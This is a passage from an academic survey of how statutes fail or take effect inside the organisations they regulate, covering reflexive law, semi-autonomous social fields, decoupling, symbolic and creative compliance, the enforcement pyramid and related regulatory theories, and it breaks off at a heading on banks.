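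Habermas argued in *Faktizität und Geltung* (1992) that interference undermined Teubner's theory, as Elmauer and Kroschinsky (2025) recount in *A Teoria Crítica dos Sistemas de Gunther Teubner*. If a single communication can belong to two systems, he reasoned, the systems are not closed to each other and must share a medium of communication. Teubner had tried to block this conclusion by insisting that each system constitutes the information anew and that interference only makes the communicative events coincide in time. But a coincidence in time gives a legislator very little means of influencing the economy. Teubner thus had to choose between interference strong enough to carry a purpose from law into the economy and interference weak enough to keep the systems closed.

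Elmauer and Kroschinsky think Habermas went too far when he used this to attack Luhmann, because he overlooked the brief, simultaneous couplings that Luhmann's theory permits. They agree that Habermas found vulnerable points in Teubner's theory, and they report that Teubner later changed his position considerably.

They also describe a practical drawback of Teubner's solution. Judges who want to take account of another system keep the code lawful/unlawful but adapt their rules to that system's self-description. The rules then become highly indeterminate, and judges adjust them case by case without claiming that the result will hold elsewhere. Luhmann had warned about this vagueness, so a method intended to protect the regulated field can strain law itself.

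Teubner was open about how modest his claim had become. He wrote in the same book that regulation through law was possible, but only "in an extremely indirect and rather uncertain way". In his view, law could not break down the barriers between closed systems, however reflexive it became.

### Luhmann's answer

Luhmann rejected even this, replying that "reflexive law can only be self-reflexive law". Jurists may see how poorly their concepts match what other people are doing and improve them. Luhmann's example was the legal concept of action, which courts use to decide who is liable. A court that learns how companies make decisions might adopt a better definition of action, but nothing guarantees that companies will then make decisions differently. Luhmann still thought that law would gain a great deal by becoming more sensitive to its social conditions in this way.

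He also doubted that lawyers, who sort everything into lawful and unlawful, could do what Teubner asked and take account of systems that sort the world differently. He questioned whether law could bear the extra burden of reflecting on its own limits while deciding cases. One possible answer is that nobody needs to master the theory. Legislators who revise a failed statute hear from the firms and residents it affected, and can learn a good deal from them without knowing what operational closure is.

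For companies, "no guarantee" is again only the weak claim about steering. A new definition of action can make a company liable for damage it could previously ignore, and many firms will then change their conduct somewhat, though perhaps not in the way the court wanted.

### A new property right in Chile

Luhmann left one opening for a compromise. He wrote that law, as it evolves, occasionally produces new legal forms that combine stability with openness to new information better than the old ones did. A *legal form* here is a basic distinction that lawyers work with, such as the one between ownership and a limited right over somebody else's property. Supporters of *reflexive legal forms* hope to create such forms deliberately. They want each new form to have a recognisable legal core, so that people know what to expect from it, but also to let legal decisions take much more account of the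 outside world.

Chile's conservation right, which became law in 2016, is an attempt at reflexive law. Its designers had found all three failures of the trilemma in the country's protected areas. The first was indifference at the areas' boundaries. The second was that the older policy seemed to have displaced people from their homes, breaking up their communities and the knowledge they shared. The third was that reliance on ordinary property rights seemed to tie legal decisions too closely to the economic value of land.

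Traditional property law usually treats conservation as a restriction on the owner. The Chilean right instead gives its holder an affirmative right to conserve the "environmental patrimony" of a piece of land, or just one of its functions, such as a forest's carbon storage. Civil lawyers already divide ownership into rights to use a thing, enjoy its fruits and dispose of it, so they can easily add a right to conserve it. The object of the right is open. People have applied it to water catchments, Indigenous sites, contaminated land and urban green areas, and have also planned to use it to protect dark skies for astronomers and silence for spiritual practice.

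This variety shows that the form is adaptable, as its designers intended, but it is little evidence of how much forest or wetland survives because of the right. The designers accept that its long-term effects still need empirical study. The right also depends on landowners agreeing to grant it, so an owner who would rather fell the trees can ignore it, which leaves room for indifference, the first failure. A parliament created the right to advance a stated goal, which is steering in the ordinary sense, even if it leaves others to decide which land to conserve and what for.

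### Messages that are hard to ignore

In *Irritation Design* (2021), the sociologist Marc Mölders argues that steering is still a viable concept, but only conditionally. Systems theorists call an outside disturbance an *irritation*. An irritation becomes information only when somebody in the disturbed system works on it in that system's own terms, and most never do. Mölders argues that the sender can improve the odds by designing a message that its addressee finds hard to ignore.

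He distinguishes three aspects of such a design. The first is timing. Journalists with a large leak may publish it in instalments so that the subject keeps coming back. The second is content. Julia Angwin, a data journalist at The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, has said that lawmakers need "small data", meaning concrete evidence of wrongdoing. The third is the social route to the addressee. A message may reach a judge through a legal commentary and a member of parliament through a local newspaper with a small print run. Organisations are the most important addressees because their staff turn general demands into particular tasks.

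Teubner had moved in a similar direction. By 2011, according to Mölders, he thought media criticism and protest were no less effective than legal sanctions at influencing transnational companies, which can escape national law by moving abroad.

Mölders claims that the chance of influence varies with the design. Researchers could test this claim, so it improves on a theory that fits every outcome, but he supports it with illustrations and leaves the systematic comparison of designs to later research. He also points out that the capacity to design irritations is very unequal, and that a society in which everyone tries to influence everyone else may change very little.

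The proposal would change less for legislators than it seems to. The factory would find it hard to ignore a fine that costs more than the filter by the river. If such a fine counts as a well-designed irritation, the proposal differs from Scharpf's position mostly in vocabulary.

### Has reflexive law escaped?

Reflexive law can fail in the same three ways as the law it was meant to replace, but the risks are different. It burdens courts less as long as the procedural duties are definite. A judge can check whether the farmers received the documents before the meeting without knowing what milk should cost. Much of the vagueness returns when a statute requires "adequate" participation or negotiation in good faith. Reflexive law is also less likely to damage the regulated field, because the people who work there keep control of their own practices. But a small school can still lose hours of teaching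 to compulsory consultations.

Under reflexive law, indifference becomes the main danger, because the less a statute prescribes about the result, the easier it is to obey without changing the result. An employer required to bargain, for example, can attend every meeting and concede nothing. Collective bargaining avoids this danger where unions want something close to what the legislators want and can make refusal expensive. Consumers can seldom make refusal expensive, as Teubner admitted, and people outside a company who bear the risks of its products may not even take part in the negotiations.

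So reflexive law does not escape the trilemma. It reduces the risk of damage somewhat but increases the risk of having no effect. It also lowers the ambition of legislators, who become responsible for the procedure and only partly for the outcome. This can be sensible when they know little about a field and the people in it know a lot. But Teubner also wanted the state to step in when self-regulation is not accountable enough. Officials can do that only if they have a standard for sufficient accountability and know the field well enough to apply it.

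## What happens to a statute inside the organisations it regulates?

Many statutes bring about little change, and several sociologists and anthropologists have offered explanations that don't depend on premises about codes or closed systems. Most of them studied particular places, such as workshops, private homes and personnel departments, and asked what people there did with a rule from outside.

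### Customs of the dress trade

The anthropologist Sally Falk Moore (1973), in *Law and Social Change: The Semi-Autonomous Social Field as an Appropriate Subject of Study*, described how New York firms made expensive ready-made dresses. A "jobber" designed the dresses, bought the cloth and showed the finished garments to shops, while a contractor's workshop did the cutting and sewing. An agreement with the garment workers' union fixed wages and hours. But a design could be sold only at a particular moment, so when orders came in everybody worked far longer than the agreement allowed. In slack months the contractor paid people who had nothing to do. The "floor lady", who supervised the workroom and also represented the union there, might draw her wages while on a cruise around the world. According to Moore, nobody could have made a profit without regularly breaking the agreement's precise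 terms.

The union employed a business agent to enforce the agreement, but he ignored violations. In return, the contractor gave him whiskey at Christmas, visited him in hospital and made his wife dresses that would have cost $300 each in a shop. The contractor also gave presents to the jobber's production man, who decided which contractor got the work, and to the examiner, who could send dresses back. Nobody could sue over a missing present, but a contractor who stopped giving them would have gone out of business.

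Moore called this kind of setting a *semi-autonomous social field*. The people in it make rules and can induce or force one another to follow them, but rules and decisions from the larger society also affect them. Law still mattered in the dress trade. The agent got a dress for his restraint only because he could have enforced the limit on hours, a power labour law had given his union. A contractor who waited months for his money was doing the jobber a favour only because he could have sued. Legislators who strengthen such rights change the bargaining, even where nobody applies the rules strictly.

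Moore concluded that many laws take effect when people inside the field can credibly threaten to call in the state. To do this, they must know their rights and be organised and independent enough to use them. Outside monitoring may help less than expected, because the business agent was a kind of monitor and had become part of the trade.

The dress trade illustrates Moore's argument but doesn't test it, because she did no fieldwork there and relied on books and on conversations with people in the business, mostly from the contractor's side. She had much better evidence for her second case, the Chagga farmers of Mount Kilimanjaro, among whom she worked in 1968 and 1969. In 1963 the Tanzanian government had abolished private ownership of land and turned every freehold into a government lease. Most Chagga stayed where they were and kept the same rights to use their plots. Fathers and uncles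 still decided which young man got which piece of land, and someone who fell out with his neighbours might go to court and find that his witnesses didn't turn up.

### Silence on the train to Groningen

John Griffiths, a sociologist of law in Groningen, built a general account of rule-following on Moore's concept. *The Social Working of Legal Rules* (Griffiths 2003) begins with a colleague who likes to work in the silent compartment of a train. If other passengers talk, he waits until the first big junction in case they get out. If they stay, he points to the silence sign. Very rarely he has to threaten to call the conductor, and he could not remember that ever failing. Most passengers keep quiet without a reminder, and the others usually respond to a fellow passenger, so the conductor is hardly involved.

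Griffiths thought the effect of a legal rule generally depends on whether people on the "shop floor" know the rule, how they understand it, and whether anyone there will insist on it. Lawyers, trade unions, professional bodies and journalists simplify and alter a statute's message before it reaches them. Officials mostly react to complaints, and the people best placed to complain often depend on those they would have to complain about.

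Griffiths gives French organ donation as an example of what legislators can miss. The law presumes that dead patients consented unless they had explicitly refused, and the family has no power to object. But intensive care doctors spend their time with the family, and they will not remove organs against its wishes. He blames much of the law's ineffectiveness on legislators who pictured a lone individual making a choice.

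The local setting can also help a statute take effect. As Griffiths points out, somebody may use an outside rule as a reason to make a local one, which people then follow without having heard of the original. For example, a foreman who has read a safety regulation may put guards on the saws and sack anyone who removes them. He has then made the regulation effective, even if none of the workers have read it.

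Griffiths argued against "instrumentalism", which treats a statute as a policy-maker's tool. He said instrumentalists assume, among other things, that people receive the law undistorted and that the state is practically the only source of rules. He expected critics to call this a straw man, and answered that the assumptions are pervasive but almost never explicit, which makes it rather hard to identify anyone who holds them. A ministry that consults intensive care doctors before it drafts a bill is still using law as a tool, but more effectively.

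He also limited his theory to *direct effects*, meaning behaviour that follows the rule. He considered whether driving on the right reduces accidents a question for engineers and psychologists, and thought no general theory could cover all such questions. His account may therefore explain why people comply with a rule, but not whether their compliance achieves the rule's purpose.

### A law for housemaids

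In 1948 the Norwegian parliament passed a temporary law on the working conditions of housemaids. To learn whether it had made any difference, Vilhelm Aubert, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri had interviewers question 218 housewives and 221 maids in Oslo. *Lovers virkning*, a Norwegian thesis chapter on the effects of laws, summarises their findings. In about half of the jobs, the working day exceeded the statute's main limit of ten hours. Few households had a written contract, although either side could demand one. A fifth of the maids had no fixed Sunday off.

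Eighteen per cent of the people concerned had never heard of the law, and a third of the maids and a quarter of the housewives could not name a single provision. Yet the researchers found practically no connection between knowing the law and obeying it, so publicising it more widely might not have improved compliance much.

The law had been in force for only about a year, which could have explained the results. Eckhoff therefore led a similar study six years later in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger. The results were much the same, except that people who knew the provisions now kept to them somewhat more often. Even then, it was unclear whether knowing the provisions had caused people to follow them.

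The study also started a debate about what the legislators had wanted. Supporters of the bill got a statute that appeared to protect maids, and opponents got one without effective means of enforcement. Both sides could vote for it, so the statute was useful in parliament whether or not it shortened maids' working hours. This explanation differs from Moore's because the weakness was already in the text when it left parliament. Inspectors or a strong union for maids would have been the obvious remedy, but legislators who agreed to the bill because it was hard to enforce had little reason to strengthen enforcement later.

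Some scholars object to calling such a law merely symbolic. Hyde (1990), in *A Theory of Labor Legislation*, argues that governments pass sweeping labour statutes mostly when workers are making trouble, and that these statutes give workers a real experience of victory. This would explain why the statutes so often declare rights but offer few remedies. Hyde acknowledges that his survey of five European countries could not prove the theory. The housemaids fit the theory badly, since a third of them could not name anything they had won. Griffiths is suspicious of appeals to symbolic value, because people who defend an ineffective law this way often just mean that it may change behaviour some day.

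Symbolic victories can also backfire. *Lovers virkning* cites Martin Luther King's complaint that civil rights laws had remained empty in practice, and his view that disappointment with them had turned many people away from non-violence.

The same chapter also criticises the researchers in the housemaid study for going straight from the statute's text to a questionnaire without first working out what they needed to measure. They ended up with 165 questions for each maid and 136 for each housewife, most of them open-ended, and said little about how they had dealt with doubtful answers.

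### Offices, policies and daily work

Unlike a housewife who ignores the law, who usually has nothing to show an inspector, a large organisation can show a policy, a committee and an officer in charge. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why these may have little to do with the work. Organisations need the confidence of governments, banks and the public, and can gain it by adopting structures that people consider proper and modern. When these structures get in the way of the work or conflict with one another, managers keep them but let employees carry on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. People trust that others are doing their jobs, and nobody inspects the work too closely.

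This can happen even when managers are sincere. A headteacher may write an anti-bullying plan and believe in it, but teachers with thirty children each have no time to fill in the forms.

Meyer and Rowan's essay was theoretical, so much of the evidence had to come from others. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (James Westphal and Edward Zajac, 2001) studied American companies that had announced they would buy back their own shares. Many did not carry out the plans, and this was more likely where chief executives had more power over their boards. This suggests that empty announcements would be harder to sustain if boards could check on the executive.

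Decoupling does not always last, however. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American primary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had long been able to keep out of their classrooms. The rules then took effect there, but enforcing them caused turmoil. Closer monitoring can therefore bring practice into line with the written rules and still harm the organisation, which is the second failure in Teubner's trilemma.

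### When judges accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, added the courts to this picture. She studied the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion and certain other characteristics. Her theory describes a circuit:

1. Congress forbids discrimination but leaves much of its meaning open, so employers cannot be sure what they have to do.
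2. Personnel managers and lawyers propose answers, such as a written policy, an equal-opportunity office or a grievance procedure. Employers copy them from one another until they look like the normal way to comply.
3. The staff who run these structures see problems as managers do. They may treat a complaint of discrimination as a clash of personalities or a case of poor supervision.
4. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers point to the policy and the procedure.
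5. Judges accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they work.
6. Other employers learn from the judgments which structures will protect them, and adopt those.

Employers end up helping to define the law that regulates them. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the field it governs. The result can be *symbolic compliance*, in which an employer adopts all the visible forms of compliance but changes its conduct little.

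She studied two parts of this process. For *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she surveyed 346 US organisations and traced when they had created equal-opportunity offices and rules after the Act. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues read a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned such offices or rules, whether they treated them as relevant, and whether they deferred to them by inferring from their presence that the employer had acted fairly. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, and when the judge had to rule on something that could not be observed, such as an employer's motives.

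In two 1998 harassment cases, the Supreme Court gave employers a further reason to set up complaint procedures. It held that an employer could defend itself against some claims by showing both that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

A judge who defers to an employer's procedures may still have decided the case correctly, because a grievance procedure that works is good evidence about an employer, and some judges may have known more about the procedures than they wrote down. Written opinions are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, since many settle before a judge decides them, perhaps including many of the strongest claims. Edelman did not claim that every structure is empty. An equal-opportunity officer may take the job seriously, even if that annoys management for years. Court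 opinions cannot show how often this happens, so finding out requires studies of who gets hired and promoted.

This cycle can be interrupted at several points. A legislature could specify more precisely what employers must do, and judges could ask how many complaints an office received and what happened to them. Employees with good lawyers or union support can also challenge the procedure itself.

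### Keeping to the letter

Precise rules are open to what Doreen McBarnet, a British socio-legal scholar, called *creative compliance*, which is conduct that satisfies the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, by McBarnet and Christopher Whelan (1991), examined how British companies kept debts out of their group accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts, and the statute defined a subsidiary partly by who held more than half of the shares. Lawyers and bankers therefore designed companies that their clients controlled in practice but that did not meet the definition. A parent might hold exactly half of the shares and appoint half of the directors, then give its own directors more votes. Investors who read the group accounts saw less debt than the parent was exposed to.

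Chagga landholders did something similar. After 1963, nobody could in theory sell unused land, because nobody owned it. Moore reports that a seller could get round this by putting up a small building and selling that. She also quotes Max Weber, who warned that private parties know their market better than legislators do and can turn a legal norm "into its very opposite".

A company that complies creatively can show its files to any inspector, so more monitoring does not help much. Clearer standards may make matters worse, because lawyers can design around an exact threshold. The usual remedy is a broader standard, such as a duty to report the economic substance of a transaction whatever its legal form. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that such standards stay broad for long. Companies press for certainty, regulators issue guidance, and the guidance becomes a new set of rules to work around.

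Defenders of the practice reply that citizens and companies must obey the text parliament passed, not somebody's idea of its spirit. They have a point, because a law's purpose can be disputed. The purpose of the housemaid law, for instance, depends on whether one asks the members who wanted to protect maids or those who made sure nobody could enforce it. The accounting schemes are an easier case, since a rule about group debts has little point if groups can choose which debts to show.

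### Consequences nobody expected

A statute can also go wrong even when people obey it and nobody looks for a way round it. Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) lists five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. They may lack the knowledge, or have no time to acquire it. They may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result too much to consider what else might follow, or act on a basic value that seems to demand the action whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the process Marx had predicted.

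The Tanzanian land reform had such a consequence on Kilimanjaro. The government meant to protect tenants from estate owners. Among the Chagga, however, some families farmed land that another family had lent to their ancestors, and acknowledged the loan with a yearly payment of beer or produce. After 1963 many of the borrowing families stopped paying, because the land now "belonged to no one". They told the lenders to pay for the coffee trees and buildings at once or give up their claim, and the lenders seldom had the cash. The reform thus transferred land rights from one group of small farmers to another. Moore thought adequate sociological analysis might have predicted effects like these.

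Without evidence of what the legislators considered, it is hard to say which of Merton's reasons applies. They may not have known about the loans, or they may have cared more about the principle that land belongs to everyone than about any particular effect. His list also cannot be used to predict which statutes will go wrong. The remedy depends on the reason, because consultation and small trials reduce ignorance and error but do little about legislators who are unwilling to consider a law's effects.

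Another objection, from Frank de Zwart's *Unintended but not Unanticipated Consequences* (2015), was that scholars had come to treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as the same thing, although policy-makers often foresee an unwelcome effect and accept it. More foresight would not have prevented those effects.

### Telling the failures apart

Suppose a legislature limits nurses' shifts to twelve hours to reduce mistakes caused by tiredness, but patients are no safer three years later. The mechanisms that could explain this would each leave different evidence.

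| Mechanism | What an investigator would find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules prevail | Nurses stay late to help colleagues, and those who leave on time lose favours | Wards with very different customs all keep to the limit |
| Legislators avoided enforcement | The penalties disappeared from the bill shortly before the vote | Inspectors have money and powers, and use them |
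| Decoupling | The hospital has a fatigue policy, but door records show fourteen-hour shifts | Shifts became shorter once the hospital adopted the policy |
| Judges accept the structure | Hospitals win cases by producing the policy, and judges do not ask for the door records | Hospitals with good policies and bad records lose |
| Creative compliance | Each shift ends after twelve hours, and another begins an hour later under a second contract | Each nurse's total hours fall, whatever the contracts say |
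| Unanticipated consequences | Nurses go home on time, but extra handovers between shifts cause new mistakes | Handovers cause no more mistakes than before |

Several of these problems can occur in one hospital, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An inspector who compares the fatigue policy with the door records will catch decoupling, but will find no violation where nurses have a second contract. A more exact definition of "shift" gives judges something firmer than a policy to rely on, but the hospital's lawyers can also use it to work out where to divide the hours. If handovers are causing the problem, enforcing the limit more strictly could put more patients at risk.

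## How did regulatory theory answer the sceptics?

From the 1980s, scholars who had spent time with inspectors and regulated firms accepted much of the sceptics' evidence and agreed that firms interpret every rule in their own terms. Their practical advice was that regulators should learn those terms and choose rules and sanctions accordingly.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) begins with a long-standing dispute between academics who studied regulation, most of whom believed that companies obey only under threat of punishment, and inspectors, most of whom believed that persuasion works better. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had watched nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States and had met managers who fitted each belief. Some thought mainly of profit and would have exploited an inspector who only gave advice.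 Others did costly things for their residents although nobody would have punished them for refusing, and they found threats insulting. Many managers had both motives, and inspectors could not tell beforehand which one they would encounter.

Under *responsive regulation*, inspectors should start with persuasion and become harsher only if the firm does not cooperate. Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid. Advice is at the wide base because inspectors use it most. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. Inspectors move up the pyramid when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it reforms. A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation and rises to *enforced self-regulation*, in which each firm writes its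 own rules, but a public agency approves them and steps in if the firm does not enforce them. Detailed government commands are at the top.

The political scientist John Scholz had already worked out why a calculating firm might cooperate with such an inspector. In his example of a factory that emits sulphur, the agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or be strict and enforce every rule. The firm can work towards the purpose of the rules or evade them.

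| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | Firm pays $2m, 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4m, 125 tons removed |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1m, 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3m, 75 tons removed |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves money by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict whatever the firm does. The firm therefore spends $3 million and the agency removes 75 tons, although both would have done better by cooperating. If they meet every year, the agency can play *tit-for-tat*, starting out flexible and then copying what the firm did the year before. Evasion now saves the firm $1 million in the first year but costs it an extra $1 million in each later year that it keeps evading. If it goes back to cooperating, it pays an extra $2 million that year. Leaving interest aside, evasion saves the firm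 money only if it thinks the agency probably won't be back next year.

This assumes that the agency always retaliates. If the firm plans to keep evading and expects the agency to be strict in only two years out of five, evasion costs an average of $1.8 million a year (0.4 × $3m + 0.6 × $1m). That is less than the $2 million that cooperation costs, so the firm can safely ignore friendly advice. A more drastic penalty may not help. If the agency's only penalty is to close the plant, which would cost the firm $101 million, and ministers would allow this in one year out of 200, evasion costs an average of $1.5 million a year. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air, which firms know it will hardly ever do. The middle layers of the pyramid matter because they contain penalties that officials can realistically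 impose.

But inspectors should keep these penalties in the background. An honest taxpayer whom an auditor treats as a cheat may try to win rather than to understand the law. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the American workplace safety agency for doing the reverse, annoying firms with frequent tiny fines while having no serious sanction behind them.

The pyramid is a good answer to Luhmann's accountant by the river. It can work even if the factory's managers don't share parliament's purpose, because the penalties grow with each refusal to comply, and other sanctions remain for managers who care about reputation or about obeying the law. It also discourages indifference, the first failure in Teubner's trilemma. It does less to prevent symbolic compliance. An inspector who finds a convincing fatigue policy in a hospital will stay at the base of the pyramid, because the hospital appears to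 be cooperating. Braithwaite's fieldwork offers some hope, since friendly inspectors often got tip-offs. Safety directors in coal mines would take them aside, explain what head office had refused to pay for, and show them the files.

Repeated dealings between the same inspector and the same firm build cooperation, but they can also lead to corruption. Moore's business agent in the dress trade, who accepted whiskey and dresses for his wife, had this sort of relationship. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted to give a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, access to all the agency's information, a seat at negotiations and the right to sue. Third parties can be corrupted too, since the business agent himself worked for a union. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted such groups to compete, so that a rival could expose and replace one that had grown too close to the firm.

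The pyramid later became popular, but the evidence for it was fairly thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, which fits the theory, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. Scott objects that few agencies control a whole pyramid, because legislatures keep the power to make rules and courts keep the power to punish. He cites research on workplace safety inspectors who seemed to escalate step by step but in fact mostly gave advice on routine visits and punished after injuries. He also points to Japan, where self-regulation is often more independent of the state. If it works there without a credible threat of escalation, severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid may not always be necessary.

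Escalation can also fail for moral reasons. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that the strategy's success depends on the regulator's ability to align law and morality. Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, had described a similar problem in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of Australian competition law. When business people and politicians do not think an offence is wrong, severe penalties seem unfair to them and provoke a political backlash, but mild ones confirm their view that the offence is trivial. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) accepts that violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive, which limits the claim that a tougher top always produces more persuasion at the base.

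### A duty to plan

The pyramid is mainly about enforcement and leaves open what the rules should require. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A company that smokes fish could face three kinds of rule. A *technology* rule requires it to install a particular refrigerator. A *performance* rule limits the bacteria in the finished fish but lets the company choose how to meet the limit. *Management-based regulation* requires the company to work out for itself where bacteria could get in, write a plan to stop them, and usually follow it.

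American food law contains a duty of this last kind. A processor draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the points where it can control a hazard. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how often to check it and what to do if something goes wrong. It must keep records, which government inspectors may read.

Which type of rule works best depends on two things. If officials can measure the harm cheaply, they can set a performance rule and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If the firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly, officials can study a few of them and prescribe a method for all. Management-based regulation has the strongest case where officials can do neither. Fresh food may have to leave the factory before the laboratory results arrive, and serious chemical accidents are so rare that a plant may go years without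 one although its safety practices are poor. Firms in these fields also differ too much for one prescribed method to suit them all. (The recommendation holds other things being equal, and real programmes often mix the types.)

Legislators also have to decide whether to require a plan, its implementation, or both. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires only planning, on the theory that firms will find savings and choose to pursue them. Leaving planning voluntary but requiring firms to carry out any plans they make can backfire. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10 per cent chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million to it. Planning is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that it will discover something that helps only the public, and that the regulator would then make it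 spend $2 million. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to plan. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to carry out the plan, in which case the law has to require both.

Requiring firms to write plans addresses the argument that legislators know too little, because the people who know the production line write the plan. It resembles reflexive law, but it has a definite public goal and penalties for firms that do not plan. Decoupling remains a danger, because a firm may leave a hidden hazard out of its plan if it knows that an inspector is unlikely to find the hazard and that fixing it would be expensive.

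The American food agencies had trouble checking even what firms did write down. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors about once a year and examined one product line. In about half of the cases that line was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the duty began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two large inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

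More detailed instructions would make inspection easier, but they would remove the flexibility that justified the approach. They would also bring back creative compliance, because firms can easily fill in a list of twelve compulsory headings.

### Regulating self-regulation

Under management-based regulation, the government becomes what Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call a "meta-regulator". It directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately. Teubner had suggested that law and business treat each other as black boxes and learn from each other's reactions. Under management-based regulation, officials instead look at how the firm makes decisions.

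Parker gave the fullest account of *meta-regulation* in *The Open Corporation* (2002), which describes how a company comes to take a public value seriously. Its senior managers first have to commit themselves to the value, often because of a scandal or a prosecution. The company then hires or trains people who understand the subject, and finally makes the value part of ordinary work, so that a salesman's bonus, for instance, no longer depends on misleading customers. Law can help at each stage. A court can take a company's compliance system into account when it sets a penalty, and legislators can protect employees who report problems. In Parker's view, companies should evaluate their own systems, regulators should check those evaluations, and both should use the results to improve the regulation itself.

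Parker's proposal addresses decoupling, because its test is whether the policy affects people's work. Its definition also includes public oversight, which makes it harder to confuse with deregulation than reflexive law was. But a judge who reduces a fine because of a compliance system has to determine whether the system works or only looks impressive, and Edelman found that American judges often did not ask. The proposal could therefore make symbolic compliance more profitable where courts are careless.

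### State law as one control among several

Other scholars gave up the assumption that the state does most of the regulating. Julia Black, a British legal scholar, called this *decentring* in a 2001 article. She argued that the knowledge needed to solve a complex problem and the power to impose a solution are spread among governments, firms, professions and others who depend on one another. Regulation in her sense can come from an industry association or an insurer as well as a ministry.

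Scott uses the term *post-regulatory state* for a similar way of thinking. He and Andrew Murray distinguish four bases of control: hierarchy, community, competition and design. State law belongs to hierarchy. Neighbours who disapprove of a noisy garage exercise control through community, and customers who take their cars elsewhere exercise it through competition. A concrete bollard controls parking by design. It works without an inspector, but it also blocks ambulances. An industry association can write the rules, monitor its members and punish them, while few public agencies can do all three.

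For the polluted river, this suggests considering other measures besides the fine. The factory's insurer could require a filter before renewing the policy, and a large customer could require one in its purchasing contract. Both would put the demand to the firm in terms of payments.

However, this only partly answers the sceptics, and it concedes a good deal to them. It shows that conduct can be controlled without much state law, but not that legislators can direct the other controllers towards the legislators' goals. An insurer wants fewer claims, so it may ignore harm to fish downstream if its policies don't cover that harm. Scott thinks law can still help by setting procedures for private regulators and shifting the balance between existing controls. He admits that after a disaster governments often turn instead to more prescriptive rules and stronger agencies.

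Robert Baldwin and Black tried to turn this wider view into advice for enforcement officials in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They argued that a regulator should consider not only whether a firm cooperates, but also how people in the firm understand the rules, which other institutions influence them, how the regulator's own tools interact, whether its programme is working, and how all of this changes. They applied the idea to environmental and fisheries controls in Britain. If skippers secretly land part of their catch at night, an official who responds only to known offences may get on very well with the fleet while the cod disappear. Baldwin and Black therefore treated detecting unknown breaches, assessing results and modifying the programme as part of enforcement.

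That directly addresses the badly placed thermometer. It also addresses side effects, because officials who assess the whole programme have some chance of noticing them. But it gives officials a very long list of things to watch. An inspectorate that can barely visit each firm once a year will not manage it, and the framework offers little guidance on what to drop when the budget runs out.

### Provisional goals

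Charles Sabel, an American social scientist, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a scholar of European governance, start from the possibility that legislators do not yet know exactly what they want. In *Learning from Difference* (2008) they describe *experimentalist governance*, which they found in many fields of European Union policy, as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress.
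2. Local bodies, such as national authorities or firms, choose their own methods.
3. They report regularly on their results and explain them to others who tried something different.
4. Everyone revises the goals, measures and procedures in the light of what they have learned.

European water law is one of their examples. Member states have to aim for "good status" in their rivers and lakes, a phrase that meant little at first. National experts worked out together how to measure it, and authorities revise their plans for each river basin every six years.

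Merton listed ignorance and error among the causes of unexpected consequences, and this cycle of revision gives legislators regular chances to correct both. Luhmann's warning about overstrain still applies, because in experimentalist governance events are supposed to change the rules. If a firm builds a treatment plant to meet this year's measure, the next revision may make the plant useless. Changing rules are a bigger problem when a court has to punish a breach than when authorities compare reports.

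Participants might also prefer to report dishonestly or not to cooperate at all. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is a *penalty default*, an outcome so unattractive to all sides that they would rather negotiate. For example, the European Commission might threaten to use competition law against energy companies if they cannot agree on rules for access to their networks. This mechanism differs from the pyramid, but it also depends on someone being able to make a believable threat.

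### Banks and their principles

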